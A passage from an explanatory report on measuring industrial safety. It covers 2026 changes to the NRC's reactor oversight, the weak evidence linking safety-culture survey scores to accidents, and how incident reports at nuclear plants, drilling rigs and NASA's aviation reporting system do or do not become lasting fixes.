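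The NRC also changed how it looks for wider weaknesses behind individual findings. Inspectors used to choose from 23 tags, and now choose from three broad areas: human performance, finding and fixing problems, and whether staff feel free to raise concerns. A site now needs 20 findings in the first area or 12 in the second within a year before the NRC identifies a theme. The threshold was once four findings with the same tag. Staff calculated that that threshold would have produced 89 themes since 2015, half of which lasted only one assessment period. The commissioners have told staff to reconsider the new thresholds.

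The largest change is to inspections. On 25 March 2026 the commissioners voted for a leaner programme which, with other changes, cuts standard inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. A typical site with two reactors would go from 2,012 hours a year to about 1,250. The new procedures, which the NRC planned to introduce on 1 July, no longer include a separate check of the indicators that companies report, though inspectors can still verify these indicators during other work.

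### When nearly everything is green

In 2025, 90 of the 95 reactors in the system were in column 1 and the other five were in column 2, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. The results used to vary more. GAO's 2006 report *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* found that 79 of 103 plants had received extra oversight at some point since 2001.

NRC staff think this is because plants have become safer. They found that the yearly number of indicators worse than green was 86% lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014, and the yearly number of findings worse than green was about 70% lower. Part of the fall in findings came from changes to the security thresholds. But unplanned shutdowns also fell by about half, and accident precursors, which are events or faults that significantly raise the risk of damage to the reactor core, fell by about 60%. The criteria for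 precursors hardly changed over this period, so the improvement is probably real.

The indicators may still no longer help to tell plants apart. In the past ten years, the only indicators to leave green at any plant were ones that track sudden disturbances in its operation. In 2025 NRC staff planned to replace the whole set, but they dropped the plan after companies said the staff already had access to the plant data they needed. The industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, has since asked the NRC to abolish two of the existing indicators, and the request was still on the NRC's *Public Meeting Agenda* (2026) for July.

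A green rating can also be wrong. In February 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. A member of the U.S. House of Representatives later complained at a hearing that the plant had been rated green in every area until then.

Another objection is that green findings never add up to a worse rating, however many a plant has. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Terrible Thirteen* compares Grand Gulf in Mississippi, which had 27 green findings in 2024, with Clinton in Illinois, which had two. Both were in column 1. Some green findings also sound serious. At Quad Cities in Illinois, workers wired two emergency generators incorrectly, and nobody noticed for eight months.

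The NRC replies that a count of green findings doesn't show how much risk there is, because each one can represent anything from almost no risk up to a one-in-a-million increase in the yearly chance of a meltdown. This is true, but 27 green findings could represent far more risk than two, so a large number is at least a reason to look more closely.

But a ranking of plants by their findings depends on how the findings are weighted and who the inspectors are. The Union of Concerned Scientists counts each white finding as five green ones, which makes Grand Gulf the second worst of the seven single-reactor plants on its list. If a white finding counted as ten green ones, Grand Gulf would be fifth. Inspectors in the NRC region that includes Grand Gulf also report more than twice as many green findings per plant as those in the south-east, and the Union accepts that this may partly explain the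 ranking.

The number of findings also depends on how hard inspectors look. In *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026), an NRC employee said that inspectors had made significant safety findings that the plants had missed. On its own scorecard for 2025, the NRC (2026) rated 12 of 17 measures green but rated its completion of standard inspections red.

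Green findings reached a low in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and rose again afterwards. With 38% fewer inspection hours, the NRC will probably find fewer problems even if the plants don't change. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) describes new criteria, introduced by the NRC in May 2026, for which problems inspectors should record. A drop in findings from now on will therefore be weak evidence that plants are getting safer. The number of unplanned shutdowns will be better evidence because it doesn't depend on how much the NRC inspects.

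## Testing whether a good score goes with fewer accidents

A scorecard with clear thresholds and prompt responses can still measure the wrong things. Comparing sites' scores with what later happens there can show whether it does. Researchers have mostly compared staff survey scores with injuries, leaks or equipment trouble. Sites with better scores usually have somewhat fewer of these, but the link is weak and it is hard to tell what causes it.

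### Kinds of validity

A measure can be valid in several ways, and each needs a different test. For a staff survey at a petrol company with many sites, the tests might be:

| Kind of validity | What it means | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The questions cover the whole subject | Experts and staff compare the questions with the company's main dangers |
| Construct | The score reflects safety climate and not something else | Check that it agrees with other measures of climate and doesn't just track how dangerous people's jobs are |
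| Concurrent | The score goes with outcomes in the same period | Compare sites' scores with this year's overfills |
| Predictive | The score goes with later outcomes | Compare this year's scores with next year's overfills |
| Incremental | The score adds to what managers already know | Check whether it improves on a forecast based on this year's overfills |

A survey can pass some of these tests without undergoing the others. Miller, Hammond and colleagues (2019), in *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry about Safety Culture*, describe one that 21,059 workers at US nuclear organisations completed. The researchers matched each question to a topic, had experts review the questions, and tried them out on staff. The answers were very consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.97. These checks are useful, but none of them involved comparing the scores with accidents.

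A survey can lack content validity if staff read its questions too narrowly. When the Department of Energy (2020) reviewed safety culture at its sites, most of the staff who explained what "safety culture" meant to them talked about worker safety, so a survey there could easily miss nuclear safety.

Poor construct validity can make a survey look better than it is. For *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010), four specialists reviewed 29 questionnaires and marked the items that asked about something other than safety climate. Half of the questionnaires with such items asked how dangerous people's jobs were. Questionnaires with more of these items correlated more strongly with past injuries. An oil driller has a riskier job than an accountant whatever their managers think about safety, so a question about job risk will correlate with injuries without measuring safety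 climate. A company that picks the questionnaire with the highest correlation may therefore pick one that measures safety climate poorly.

### What the pooled studies found

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, so its average depends less on chance in any one of them. Morrow and colleagues summarise three meta-analyses, by Clarke (2006), Christian and others (2009), and Beus and colleagues. The correlations between safety climate and accidents or injuries ranged from −0.22 to −0.39, meaning that better scores went with fewer accidents or injuries. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, which is 5% to 15%.

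Another way to read these numbers is to imagine dividing sites into a better and a worse half by survey score, and then again by accident rate. If both measures follow a bell curve, the chance that a site from the worse half on the survey is also in the worse half for accidents is:

chance = 1/2 + arcsin(|r|) / π

This gives 57% for a correlation of −0.22 and 63% for −0.39, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A regulator with hundreds of sites to inspect could make some use of such a score, but it is a poor basis for judging a single site.

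The correlation also varies widely between settings. For groups of workers surveyed before the injuries happened, Beus and colleagues estimated an average correlation of −0.24, but the true figure could be anywhere from −0.65 to +0.18 depending on the setting. The longer a study counted injuries after the survey, the weaker the correlation became. An old survey is therefore a poor guide to injuries, although nobody knows how quickly a survey goes out of date.

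Some questions predicted later injuries better than others. Perceived management commitment to safety had a correlation of −0.30 with later injuries, and this varied much less between settings. Scores for safety procedures and safety communication each had a correlation of about +0.19, meaning higher scores went with more injuries, though each figure came from only four studies. Only two studies covered recordable injuries alone, and their average correlation was close to zero.

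Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst (2018), in *Safety climate and safety outcomes*, pooled 120 samples with 81,213 people to compare general questionnaires with ones written for a particular industry. Industry-specific questionnaires were better at predicting safe behaviour and how much risk people felt they faced. General ones were better at predicting adverse events other than accidents and injuries. Neither kind was clearly better at predicting accidents or injuries. A company can therefore choose by other criteria, such as whether it wants to compare itself with other industries or get detailed advice about its own.

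### Injuries also change the score

Suppose a petrol site has a fire in March and surveys its staff in June. The staff give managers low marks, and a researcher finds that low marks go with fires. The survey did not predict this fire, because the fire came first and may have lowered the marks.

Many of the studies have this problem because past injury records are available immediately, while future ones take a year or more to collect. Beus and colleagues analysed the two kinds of study separately. Across 10 results covering 251 groups of workers, climate scores had a correlation of −0.29 with past injuries. Across 11 results covering 448 groups, the correlation with later injuries was −0.24. The difference is too small to show which effect is larger.

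Clarke had found the opposite pattern, with correlations of −0.22 for past accidents and about −0.35 for later ones. But her analysis combined individual scores with group averages, and only six of her studies measured climate first and counted accidents afterwards. Past injuries probably affect climate scores about as much as those scores predict injuries.

A survey that reflects past accidents can still be useful, because it shows that staff have noticed them. But it predicts future accidents less well than its correlation suggests. Surveying staff before the injuries happen helps, but other explanations remain. Corroded pipes, for example, may cause both low marks at a refinery this year and leaks next year, whatever its staff believe about their managers.

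### When the same people supply both figures

Safety climate correlates much more strongly with safe behaviour, at 0.43 to 0.61 in the meta-analyses that Morrow and colleagues summarise. But employees report this behaviour themselves, often in the same questionnaire that measures safety climate. Someone in a good mood may rate both her employer and her own conduct highly, and careless answers can make even unrelated scales correlate.

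A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose climate and behaviour are completely unrelated, but each score is partly a matter of the respondent's mood:

score = √m × mood + √(1 − m) × everything else

If all three quantities have a variance of 1, mood accounts for a share m of the variation in each score, and the correlation between the two scores is also m. If mood accounts for 40% of the variation, the scores will have a correlation of 0.40 even if the things they measure are unrelated. Nobody knows the true share, so it is unclear how much of the correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 reflects a real relationship. Readers who see a high correlation, such as the 0.62 between climate and safety performance in *Enhancing hospital safety*, should first check whether the same people supplied both sets of scores.

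Researchers can avoid this by watching people work. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* surveyed factory workers at the start of a safety programme and again a year later, and compared their answers with how safely they behaved. Workers' views on the importance of safety training predicted their behaviour. But changes in climate scores did not necessarily match changes in behaviour, so a company can't assume that a rise in its survey score means people are working more safely.

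Injury records have a different weakness, which is under-reporting. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit which suggested that up to two thirds of workplace injuries go unreported, partly because workers fear punishment. Suppose one site has 20 injuries but staff report only 8 because the safety climate is bad, while another site has 10 injuries and reports 9. The first site would appear safer despite having twice as many injuries. This kind of under-reporting would make the link between climate and injuries look weaker than it is, so the published correlations may be either too low or too high.

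### The US nuclear study

The 2010 survey of 63 US nuclear sites offers a better test than most, because its outcomes came from plant and regulatory records and not from the questionnaire. Morrow and colleagues compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and again in 2011. These are the correlations for the overall score, with an asterisk for those the researchers marked as significant at the 5% level:

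| Measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Allegations that staff made to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings tagged with a wider weakness | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Those tagged as human performance | −0.28* | −0.12 |
| Those tagged as finding and fixing problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Recurring weaknesses that concerned the NRC | −0.23 | −0.26* |
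| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Electricity output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Injuries causing lost or restricted days, or death | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Sites with better scores had fewer problems on nearly every measure. But each figure is imprecise. For n sites, the usual 95% interval for a correlation r comes from Fisher's method, which converts r to a scale on which the error is about the same for every value and then converts back:

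interval = tanh(artanh(r) ± 1.96 / √(n − 3))

The interval for the −0.27 correlation between survey scores and the next year's unplanned shutdowns runs from −0.49 to −0.02, so the true link could be anywhere from fairly strong to almost nothing. The interval for chemical impurities, −0.63 to −0.23, is stronger evidence of a link because it lies further from zero.

It would be a mistake to read too much into the asterisks, because the 2011 figure for injuries (−0.25) just misses significance, while the almost identical figure for recurring weaknesses (−0.26) just reaches it. In Morrow and colleagues' results, sites with better scores for decision-making and questioning attitude had significantly fewer injuries in 2011 (−0.28 and −0.33), although they conclude that injuries were the only measure with no significant link to safety culture.

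#### How much could be chance

Morrow and colleagues correlated the overall score and nine factor scores with 11 measures in each of two years, giving 220 correlations. They marked 97 as significant, when about 11 would be expected by chance if the scores and measures were unrelated. But the scores overlap so much that most of the 97 repeat each other.

A fairer test uses only the overall score and the 11 measures for 2011. Seven of the 11 correlations were significant, whereas chance alone would produce about one significant correlation for every two such sets. A common safeguard is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, which here means that a correlation has to be stronger than about −0.35. Only the correlations for chemical impurities and staff allegations pass. The others are probably not all due to chance, since every correlation for 2011 is in the same direction,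 but none of them is reliable on its own.

Results for the separate factors were less stable. In 2010 the training score had the strongest correlation of all with unplanned shutdowns, at −0.46. A year later the correlation was −0.09. Someone who saw only the 2010 result might have spent heavily on training to prevent shutdowns.

The researchers also used all nine factor scores together to account for each outcome. For most of the 2010 measures, the scores explained 23% to 52% of the variation between sites. But with 63 sites, nine columns of random numbers would explain about 15% (9/62) of the variation on average. For 2011, the combined scores were significant for only two measures. After the standard correction for the number of scores, they explained 39% of the variation in allegations and 15% of the variation in impurities.

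#### What else could explain the link

The 2010 figures can't show whether the survey predicts anything. Staff answered it between June and August, while the outcomes cover the whole calendar year, so an unplanned shutdown in February could have lowered the scores.

The 2011 figures come after the survey, but they still don't show that it adds anything to the plant's record. A plant with many shutdowns in 2010 may have low morale that summer and many shutdowns again in 2011. A test of incremental validity would hold the 2010 record constant:

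adjusted r = (r₂ − r₁ × a) / √((1 − r₁²) × (1 − a²))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the score's correlations with the outcome in 2010 and 2011, and a is the correlation between the plants' outcomes in the two years. Morrow and colleagues don't report the value of a. If it were 0.5 for unplanned shutdowns, the survey's link with shutdowns in 2011 would shrink from −0.27 to −0.11, and managers would learn little from the survey that they couldn't see in the previous year's shutdowns. The link with chemical impurities would still be about −0.4 whether a is 0.5 or 0.8.

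Several outcomes also depend on people's judgement. NRC inspectors decide which findings to tag with a wider weakness and whether a recurring weakness is a concern. If they think a plant is badly run, they may look harder and tag more, and staff who know the plant's reputation may give it lower marks in the survey. The tags were also designed to pick up signs of poor safety culture, so a correlation between them and survey scores is some evidence that both reflect the same thing (construct validity), but much weaker evidence that plants with low scores are more dangerous.

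Allegations have a version of the shared-source problem, because employees who distrust their managers are likely both to give low marks in a survey and to take their complaints to the NRC. Allegations are therefore a good check on whether people answered the survey honestly, but a weaker measure of danger.

The results for unplanned shutdowns and chemical impurities are the most interesting because these measures depend least on opinion. Impurities corrode equipment slowly, and keeping them low takes steady attention from many people. A plant where staff think safety comes first would plausibly do this better. The study therefore gives reasonable evidence that the survey reflects how carefully people run a plant, but it doesn't show that raising the score would make them more careful.

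### Why other studies disagree

Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, ran a similar test on process safety. They surveyed 7,728 employees at 62 sites of one large manufacturer that works with hazardous chemicals, and compared the answers to 12 questions with releases, fires and property damage in the year before and the year after the survey. They concluded that process safety climate is both a leading and a lagging indicator.

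Their results support this less well than they suggest. The 12 questions and 24 incident counts give 288 correlations, of which 15 were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 14. Only five of the 15 involved incidents after the survey, fewer than the roughly seven expected by chance.

One or two questions may still be real exceptions. Nine of the 15 significant results came from one question, whether the site does a good job of routine housekeeping, and five from another, whether people correct safety problems promptly. Housekeeping scores had a correlation of −0.44 with small fires the following year. Two questions that sound more important had no link with incidents: whether operators can shut equipment down when safety devices fail, and whether managers focus on process safety in audits. Payne and colleagues point out that the company had a strong safety record and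 that many of its sites may have been equally good on these points. If so, their answers would have been too similar to reveal a link with incidents.

Studies that follow workplaces over time have also had mixed results. Morrow and colleagues describe three:

- Zohar (2000) found that work groups with a worse climate at one manufacturer had more minor injuries over the next five months.
- Mearns and others (2003) compared climate with accidents at 13 offshore installations. The correlations pointed the expected way but were not significant, and they were weaker in the second year.
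- Neal and Griffin (2006) followed work groups for five years. A better climate predicted more motivation to work safely, which in turn predicted safer behaviour, and safer behaviour predicted fewer accidents the next year. Climate itself did not predict accidents.

These studies may conflict less than they seem to. If the true correlation between climate and later injuries is −0.24, as Beus and colleagues estimate, a study of 13 installations has about a 12% chance of finding a significant result, and a study of 63 sites has slightly less than an even chance. Reaching an 80% chance would take about 134 sites, and the US nuclear industry had 65 in 2010. Most companies have far fewer, so they can't validate a survey by comparing their own sites, though a large company may have enough work groups to try comparing those instead.

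Neal and Griffin's result also makes sense if climate affects accidents only through behaviour. Suppose climate correlates with behaviour at 0.5, and behaviour correlates with accidents at −0.3. Climate would then correlate with accidents at 0.5 × −0.3, or −0.15, which is hard to detect even in a large study. Managers who want earlier and clearer evidence should therefore look at behaviour or the condition of critical controls, as well as accidents.

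### Does improving the culture prevent accidents?

Managers mostly want to know what will happen if they improve the culture, and they can't learn that from a correlation between sites. The better test is to change something, see whether the score rises, and then whether accidents fall.

Few researchers have tested whether organisations with good safety culture scores have fewer accidents. Cole, Stevens-Adams and Wenner (2013), in *A Literature Review of Safety Culture*, called the link between culture and safety performance "tenuous at best". Most of the studies they found that compared the two either did not describe an attempt to improve the culture or did not measure the attempt's effect. Branch and Olson (2011), in *Review of the Literature Pertinent to the Evaluation of Safety Culture Interventions*, looked for guidance the NRC could use when a plant promises to fix its culture. They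 found no simple method for fixing a culture or for judging in advance whether a plan will work, and noted that deliberate attempts to change established organisations often fail.

A study at Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington state, shows how hard it is to interpret even a successful programme. A contractor there manages 177 underground tanks of radioactive waste. After workers reported breathing vapours from the tanks, the contractor improved communication, trained managers and set up staff teams to propose changes. Between its 2017 and 2020 workforce surveys, the overall score rose slightly but significantly.

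*Interpretive Guide* (King and Hammond, 2023) explains the study to safety managers and reprints it in full. The researchers compared four survey scores with 29 performance indicators and reported several significant links. But only 6% of the correlations with monthly indicators and 2% of those with quarterly indicators were significant, and about 5% would be significant by chance alone.

Some of these links were also the opposite of what one would expect. In 2020, higher leadership scores went with more sudden problems, such as pipe breaks and power losses. The researchers suggest that visits from senior managers might distract workers. That is possible, but if higher scores had gone with fewer problems, they could have credited the same visits with preventing them. Because this explanation came after the result, it needs to be tested on new data.

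A simple comparison of first aid cases looks more promising. The contractor averaged 7.9 a month in the 21 months up to October 2017 and 5.7 a month in the next 29, with about the same number of staff. The drop is too large to be luck, but there was no similar site without the programme to compare against, so we can't tell whether the programme caused it. Workers may also have become less likely to report minor injuries. A working group of the department's contractors (EFCOG, 2020) warns that injury and complaint counts can show that behaviour is changing but not whether a site's culture is good or bad.

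A company with many sites could run a much better test at little extra cost. It could draw lots to decide which half of its sites start the programme this year and which start next year, then compare the two groups over the first year. Drawing lots prevents managers from starting with their best sites or the ones they worry about most. Someone from outside each site should check the outcomes, such as failed alarm tests, so that a change in reporting isn't mistaken for a change in safety.

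Branch and Olson also recommend writing down in advance how a programme is supposed to work. At a petrol site, the steps might be that supervisors thank people who report faults, staff then report more of them, technicians repair them sooner, and fewer alarms fail their tests. If reports double but just as many alarms fail, managers can see that the repairs are the problem and that encouraging more reports won't help.

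### No score has passed a test against catastrophes

No study validates a safety score against catastrophes. The nuclear study included no accident that damaged a reactor. At the chemical company that Payne and colleagues studied, even incidents causing more than $150,000 of damage were too rare to analyse.

More data will not solve this soon. Suppose sites average one major accident per 1,000 years, and low-scoring sites have accidents at twice the rate of high-scoring ones. Researchers would need about 68 major accidents for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the same calculation as for a halved injury rate. The 65 US nuclear sites would take more than 1,000 years to have that many.

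The evidence that culture matters in catastrophes comes instead from accident investigations. Griffin and Curcuruto point out that reviews of major accidents consistently find that the way managers ran the organisation contributed. But investigators rarely examine similar sites that had no accident, some of which might have just as many overdue repairs and discontented staff. The Texas City staff survey is more persuasive because workers answered it before the explosion. However, it is only one case, and nobody knows how many refineries with equally frightened workers never exploded.

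Researchers therefore use proxies, which are more frequent events that they hope are related to catastrophes. It is tempting to reason that if good scores go with fewer shutdowns, and fewer shutdowns go with fewer meltdowns, good scores must go with fewer meltdowns. But weak correlations don't combine like this. If the score has a correlation of r₁ with the proxy, and the proxy has one of r₂ with the catastrophe, the correlation between score and catastrophe can be anywhere in this range:

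r₁ × r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²) × (1 − r₂²))

With a correlation of −0.27 for the first link and an assumed 0.3 for the second, the correlation between the score and catastrophes could be anywhere from −1.00 to +0.84. A better score could therefore go with either more or fewer catastrophes.

A proxy is convincing when we know how it leads to the accident. We know that failed alarms make a tank fire more likely, even without a correlation to show it. A survey of staff attitudes is a less direct measure, because attitudes affect the risk of fire only through what people do about the alarms. A company can check whether sites with better survey scores have fewer failed alarms, even if it never has a fire.

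Proxies are also better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. Texas City's many leaks were strong evidence that its controls were failing, regardless of its staff survey results. A year without leaks would have been weaker evidence that the controls were working, because a fault that had never caused a leak could still have caused an explosion.

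## Turning reports and investigations into changes that last

Managers at the Texas City refinery knew about hundreds of leaks a year, but it still exploded. Measuring a danger reduces it only if reports lead to lasting changes. That process can fail at any step between the report and the change, so each step needs its own measure.

### Correcting a fault and questioning a rule

The organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished between single-loop learning, which corrects a deviation without questioning the target, and double-loop learning, which questions the target itself. Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, uses the example of a thermostat set to 68°F. Turning the heat on or off to keep the room at that temperature is single-loop learning, while double-loop learning would be asking whether 68°F is the right temperature.

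A technician at the petrol site who finds and repairs a broken alarm has done single-loop learning. If alarms of this type keep breaking in the six months between tests, managers might ask whether two tests a year are enough, or whether the site should fill any tank that has only one alarm. Asking these questions is double-loop learning, because the answers could change the site's rules.

Most learning should be single-loop, since a site that reopened its rules after every faulty alarm would get little done. But Argyris worried that organisations suppress double-loop learning because it often gets someone into trouble. He describes executives at a large newspaper who treated each other as rivals and hoped that a tighter financial system would solve the problem. A year later some errors had disappeared, but the new system hid the more difficult ones, and the executives admitted that their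 rivalry had become harder to address. Managers could misuse a safety scorecard in the same way, by adding indicators to avoid an argument about production pressure.

### Two warnings before Deepwater Horizon

On 23 December 2009, gas and drilling mud came up onto the Sedco 711, a Transocean rig in the North Sea. A barrier in the well had passed its test and then failed. The crew trusted the test, so they looked for other explanations when their readings became abnormal. The blowout preventer sealed the well and nothing caught fire, but the CSB reports that the event caused 11 days of delay and cost about €5.2 million.

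Transocean's response was mostly single-loop. The company reminded crews to watch for kicks (fluid entering the well), but it did not examine why the crew had explained away the readings or how to stop other jobs from interfering with mud-level monitoring.

Even the reminder never reached Deepwater Horizon. Transocean emailed a shorter version to the manager who was supposed to forward it to rigs in the Gulf of Mexico, but he was on holiday, and neither he nor his stand-in passed it on. The company also put it in an electronic document system, which alerted only subscribers.

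The Deepwater Horizon crew had a warning on 8 March 2010, six weeks before the blowout, when fluid flowed into the well (a "kick"). They took about 30 minutes to notice, and 35 barrels had entered by the time they regained control. In 2009, Transocean's crews detected 84% of kicks before 20 barrels had entered, so this response was slow by the company's standards.

Nobody investigated what the delay meant for safety. BP required staff to enter such events in its incident reporting system, but no one did, and the team leader for the well later said he hadn't known about the requirement. BP's specialists studied the kick but concentrated on geology and predicting pressure. Transocean's report gave abnormal pressure as the cause and listed no corrective actions. After the blowout, the BP team leader called the crew's response on 8 March "very poor".

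A better investigation would have examined why the crew took half an hour to notice the kick, and whether crews on other rigs had also been slow. Crews had been slow on the Sedco 711, and on another Transocean rig off West Africa in February 2009. Nobody can know whether examining these questions would have prevented the blowout. Both companies had examined the kick, so a scorecard that counted investigations would have shown no problem.

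### How a nuclear plant handles a report

Nuclear plants record problems in a corrective action programme, which tracks each one until someone has fixed it. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Corrective Action Program Benchmarking Report* (2000) describes the programmes at six US plants. Suppose a worker at one of them, Millstone in Connecticut, had found a leaking pump that year. The report would have gone through these steps:

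1. The worker enters the problem on any computer at the site.
2. Within 24 hours, a trained screener decides whether the pump can still do its job, whether the plant must tell the regulator, and whether anyone is in danger.
3. A team from several departments, which meets every day, ranks the report and gives it to one department.
4. If the problem is serious, an analyst from that department looks for the root cause. A mentor grades the analysis on how well it describes the event, considers whether the fault exists elsewhere, explains the causes and proposes actions. It needs at least 80% to go forward.
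5. Senior managers review the analysis and check progress every two weeks.
6. About six months after the fix, the department checks whether it worked, and senior managers review that check.

Before the report closes, someone tells the worker what the investigation found, in person if possible. Plants can also share what they learn. Managers at one company's plants discussed new reports on a daily conference call. Another company's plants shared a database.

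The check after six months is easy to neglect, because by then the pump is running and people are working on other things. At Millstone, the department that made the fix also checked it. Palo Verde in Arizona had a separate division do the check, which is probably better because its staff have less reason to be lenient. The Institute chose the six plants for their self-assessments, low costs and reputations, so its report doesn't show that these practices prevent accidents.

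The NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), the inspection procedure in force since September, directs inspectors to look for such checks after serious problems and to examine whether the plant assessed the risk before postponing a repair. But inspectors now have less time for this. According to Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, the dedicated inspection team has shrunk from four people to two and now covers one area instead of four. It visits every three years, for 64 to 81 hours per site.

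This team no longer treats staff fear of retaliation for reporting as a core topic. Inspectors can choose to examine it in a separate yearly review. Saving time this way is risky, because a plant can't fix problems that its staff are afraid to report.

Staff also stop reporting problems if nothing changes as a result. After an accident in February 2021 at a federal research reactor in Maryland, the regulator ordered the reactor's managers to rebuild their corrective action programme. Gahan (2023), in *NCNR Corrective Action Program Implementation*, says that experience with the old programme had led the workforce to see it as, at best, "a paperwork exercise".

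### How aviation handles a report

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Dulles airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic control clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling everyone else, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

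The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in 1976. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA asked NASA to run the system because it thought people would not trust a body that could also punish them.

Suppose a pilot nearly turns onto closed pavement because the markings are unclear, and she reports this online or by post. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts, typically former pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen the report within five working days, and one of them may phone her for details. They combine the report with others of the same event, remove anything that could identify her, and destroy the original. If the danger is serious, they alert whoever can fix it. They also add selected reports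 to a public database and publish lessons in a monthly newsletter.

In 2023 Los Angeles airport responded to such an alert by agreeing to enlarge and move a painted "X" that marked closed pavement. NASA can't order changes like this. Because the system is confidential, NASA destroys the original report, and after that nobody can ask the pilot whether the new markings solved her problem. A nuclear plant can follow one pump from report to repair, but it is less likely than NASA to notice that crews at several companies are making the same mistake.

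By April 2026 NASA had received over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports. Many of the other reports are still useful because they describe known problems or contribute to research. But InvestigateWest, a news outlet, reported some years ago that NASA's staff could fully process only 20% of reports. If the number of reports grows and staffing doesn't, analysts have to leave more of them unexamined.

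### What to measure at each stage

| Stage | Measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Reports per worker; share from front-line staff | Staff may report more because there are more problems |
| Ranking | Share of reports ranked within 24 hours; how often an outsider agrees with the ranking | A quick ranking can be wrong |
| Investigation | Share of analyses that pass independent grading | A well-written analysis can miss the cause |
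| Action | Time to closure; share of strong actions | Staff can close a report before the problem is fixed |
| Checking | Share of fixes that still work after six months; recurrence | A narrow definition hides repeats |

The share of reports from each group shows where an organisation may be missing problems. In February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots sent 53% of the reports NASA received, and mechanics sent 3%. To find out which group reports less readily, NASA would have to divide each group's reports by the number of people in that group.

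Time to closure shows whether problems wait too long. Palo Verde aimed to have fewer than 75 reports older than 180 days. But a shrinking backlog doesn't prove that staff are fixing problems faster, because in a steady state:

open reports = new reports per week × average weeks to close

A plant can cut its backlog of reports by 90% by closing them ten times as fast or by accepting a tenth as many. The Utilities Service Alliance, a group of nuclear operators, reports a 90% cut at the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota. The group also describes new screening rules that send less important problems to other systems. The rules may be sensible, but the backlog figure alone can't show how much faster the plant fixed problems.

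A corrective action is stronger the less it relies on people remembering to do the right thing. After a tank nearly overfills, an email telling operators to be careful is weak. Having a second operator confirm the level is stronger, and a valve that closes automatically is stronger still. By this standard, Transocean's reminders after the Sedco 711 event were weak. Strong actions still need checking because they can add new problems. A new valve, for example, is another part that can fail.

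Recurrence is the most direct test of whether a fix worked, but the result depends on what counts as a repeat. The Nuclear Energy Institute's example definition requires the task, the cause and the consequence all to be similar. It would probably not link the Deepwater Horizon event of 8 March to the Sedco 711 event, because the first crew were drilling and the second were preparing a finished well. For dangerous events, it is better to count every repeat of the same failed control, which in both cases was the crew's ability to detect a kick.

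### From 1,000 anomalies to 34 lasting changes

Suppose a company has 1,000 anomalies in a year, such as faulty alarms and confusing instructions. The percentages below are invented, but they show how quickly the losses add up:

| Stage | Share that gets through | Number left | Lasting changes if this share rises by 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff notice the anomaly | 70% | 700 | 38 |
| They report it | 40% | 280 | 42 |
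| An investigation finds the cause | 50% | 140 | 40 |
| The company agrees a change that deals with the cause | 60% | 84 | 39 |
| Someone makes the change | 80% | 67 | 38 |
| The change still works a year later | 50% | 34 | 40 |

Multiplying these percentages leaves only 34 lasting changes, even though none of them looks terrible. An improvement of ten percentage points helps most at the weakest stage, reporting, where it would raise the total to 42. The same improvement in making agreed changes would raise it only to 38.

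However, this assumes that the later stages can handle more work. If the company has only enough investigators to find 140 causes a year, 70 extra reports will join the queue, and the total will stay at 34. The company would do better to hire investigators or make sure that its changes last. More reports could still help if they let the investigators choose more important problems.

The stages also affect each other. If staff see that their reports change nothing and the share they report falls from 40% to 20%, only 17 lasting changes remain. A manager who sees few reports may campaign for more reporting, when the problem is that nobody carries out the repairs.

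The goal is to prevent harm, not to make as many lasting changes as possible. One new shut-off valve may prevent more harm than 30 clearer signs, so managers should track the most dangerous anomalies separately through each stage.

### Why a rising number of reports is ambiguous

In a study published in 1996, Amy Edmondson compared drug errors in eight units at two hospitals. She expected better-led units to have fewer errors, but they had more on record. Another researcher, who did not know the error rates, then observed the units and interviewed staff. Nurses tended to discuss mistakes openly in units with many recorded errors and to fear blame in units with few. The better-led units therefore probably had more errors on record because staff were more willing to reveal them, not because they made more. However, eight units is a small sample, and nobody could count the errors that stayed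 hidden.

Reports through Boeing's "Speak Up" system had risen by 500% by April 2024, after a panel blew out of a 737 Max 9 in flight that January. Boeing called the rise "progress toward a robust reporting culture", according to Flying's *Boeing Workers Reluctant to Speak Up, FAA Panel Tells Senate*, although an expert panel had found in February that staff were reluctant to raise concerns.

A rise of 500% means six times as many reports. If each problem leads to at most one report, then:

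reports = problems × share of problems that staff report

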